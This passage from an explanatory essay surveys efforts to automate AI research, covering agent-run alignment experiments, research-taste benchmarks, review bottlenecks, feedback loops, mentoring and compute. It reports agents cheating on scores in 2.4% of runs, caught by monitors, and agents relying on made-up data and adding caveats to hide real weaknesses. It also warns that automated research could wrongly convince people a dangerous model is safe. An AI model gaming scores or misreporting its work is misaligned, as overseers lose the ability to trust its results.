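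Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried this approach on whole projects. They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering the user, in small open models. For each one, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find training methods that would reduce it. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, read what the other agents had found and tried again.

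Chen and colleagues made the score hard to cheat. It was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. But monitors still caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs, which the team excluded. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

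For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

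The contest was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried 163 methods for deception alone. Chen and colleagues accept this and take the result as support for dividing the labour, so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the chips for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

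An earlier Anthropic project had a similar result on a harder question, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Favaro and Clark report that two researchers recovered about 23% of the possible gain in a week, while agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), wrote that the field had many more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents can ease that shortage in directions where someone has defined a score for measuring progress.

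### Projects without one

Many research questions have no score for judging the answers. A group led from Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on each. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two write-ups and firmly rejected both.

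Some of the research directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers. But the agents dropped the ambitious ones within a day, based on poor or made-up data, and never went back to them. When their own automated reviews found real weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The organisers are well-known sceptics of rapid AI progress, though they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Some of the failures, such as leaving money unspent, may come from the software around the model and be easy to fix. Giving up on a good idea after one bad test is harder to fix, and inexperienced human researchers do it too.

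### Whether models have research taste

Agents could relieve the shortage of research taste if they could tell good proposals from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in AI safety in *TASTE* (2026). They had Claude write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

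The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time, based on how often the scores of people outside the original discussion pointed the same way. Guessing gives 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points over 92 pairs, so Fable 5 was roughly two standard errors above chance. The other models, including several released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, were no better than guessing.

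However, expert preferences are only a proxy for good judgement, and nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which would succeed. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% figure applies to the clearest cases. Some of them had worked in the field for just six months. A model that disagrees with these ten people does not necessarily have poor taste.

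Favaro and Clark describe a test closer to daily research. They found 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

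Together, the two results favour the human researchers. If a fraction *f* of all decisions are wrong turns, the model's suggestion wins 0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*) of the time, which is more than half only when *f* is above 0.68. Anthropic's researchers would have to take wrong turns in more than two thirds of their decisions for Claude's suggestions to be better than their own choices more often than not. A model that warned them of likely mistakes would still be useful.

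OpenAI's staff also credit people with most of the important ideas. iXBT reports that specialists in post-training and safety said humans came up with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in pretraining said they had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another believed their own judgement of which ideas deserved attention was still better than the agents', but doubted this would last.

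### The time it takes to check

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier labs. Many expected agents to speed up research at first, with human oversight limiting the pace. One professor thought that once agents could complete whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them any way they could. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than lab researchers were.

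Anthropic has already run into the first of these limits, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If a change takes six hours to write and half an hour to review, one person can finish about 1.2 changes in an eight-hour day. If agents do all the writing, the same person can review 16. But if the agents' code takes two hours to review because nobody on the team knows it, the number falls to four. Anthropic now has Claude review every change too, and a retrospective test suggested that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

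Research results are harder to check than code. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, ran three automated projects that each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of changes. Researchers who read through them often misunderstood what had happened. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that research automated in this way could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Checking agents' work takes experienced people, so adding agents may worsen a lab's shortage of such people.

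### How strong the feedback is

Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, given that each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On their calibration, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

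The gap between 9% and 15% a point is wider than it looks, because the percentages compound. If models gain 15 points in a year, roughly the recent pace, research becomes 3.6 times as productive at 9% a point and about eight times as productive at 15%. The 9% may also be too high, because it depends on the kind of self-report that METR found unreliable. If the true gain over those 15 points were twofold, the figure would be under 5%. But Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. The writer Ramez Naam is more doubtful, estimating in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (2026) that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong.

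Progress can speed up even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, as long as labs keep buying chips. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of the company's progress came from later stages of training, but has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may explain some of this pattern, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. The faster improvement is probably real, but the loss figures can't show whether agents, people or extra chips produced it.

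### Learning judgement when agents do the junior work

Favaro and Clark describe how people usually advance at Anthropic. They start with tasks that someone else has specified, then get a goal and choose the method themselves, and eventually decide which problems are worth solving. Agents are best at the first stage. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

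If companies give that work to agents, newcomers may lose the practice and the contact with experienced colleagues that teach them judgement. There are signs that this contact is already declining. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Questions on one of the company's main technical help channels also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another channel staffed by people. An Anthropic employee called each small favour that Claude now does "a lost bid for human collaboration".

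This evidence shows that people ask one another for less help, but it doesn't show that they learn less. Much of that help was with broken infrastructure, which may have taught them little about choosing problems. Agents also give newcomers more experiments to learn from, and the number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. How much they learn depends on whether they study the results, which is harder when an agent has designed the experiment, run it and written the summary.

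Newcomers may also learn judgement by directing agents. *TASTE* and the study of alignment failures each had a first author in Anthropic's Fellows Program, and both projects required the fellows to decide what a good result would look like. But Anthropic selects its fellows carefully and gives them mentors, so their experience is poor evidence of what will happen to the average new graduate.

If companies do hire fewer juniors, the number of mentors will later grow more slowly. In the illustration with four trainees per mentor, a tenth of whom became mentors, the number of mentors grew by 30% a year. With two trainees per mentor it would grow by 10%. If those trainees also learned less, so that only one in 20 became a mentor, it would not grow at all. A company that trains fewer people saves money now, but most of the later cost is spread across the whole field.

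### Whether compute becomes the tighter limit

If agents could do all of the research, Favaro and Clark expect that the supply of compute would largely determine its pace. OpenAI also thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. A survey in its November report gives some idea of how researchers value compute and staff now. OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount.

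If both answers measure the same benefit, losing 30% of the chips would hurt a team as much as losing 40% of the people. If progress is compute to the power *α* times labour to the power 1 − *α*, the two losses reduce progress equally when *α* is about 0.59, since 0.7<sup>0.59</sup> and 0.6<sup>0.41</sup> are both about 0.81. So 1% more compute would help about 1.4 times as much as 1% more staff, which is close to the low end of the range that the labs' budgets imply.

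In the same answers, staff said they would accept about 19% less progress to keep the agents. That means agents make a team only about 1.2 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 times implied by Kwa's figures. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up their colleagues, so neither number deserves much weight.

Agents also turn part of the labour shortage into a shortage of chips. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of about $350,000 for junior pay there, though running the agents costs OpenAI less than the list price. Chips that are running agents can't be used for experiments, so a lab will want to stop adding agents at some point, even if it has plenty of work for them.

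In August, security rules cut the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning experiments on its strongest models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly shifted to experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. This fits the view that compute is scarce, but people will use free chips even for work of little value, so the replacement experiments may have been worth much less.

How much a lab gains from agents' ideas depends on how well it can choose between them. Suppose again that a lab can run ten experiments a month and has 100 waiting, five of them useful. If agents increase this to 1,000 waiting and 50 useful, a lab that picks at random gains nothing, because the same share of its experiments will be useful. A lab with perfect judgement would have run out of useful experiments in the first month, but now has enough for five months. It would need more chips to get through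 them faster.
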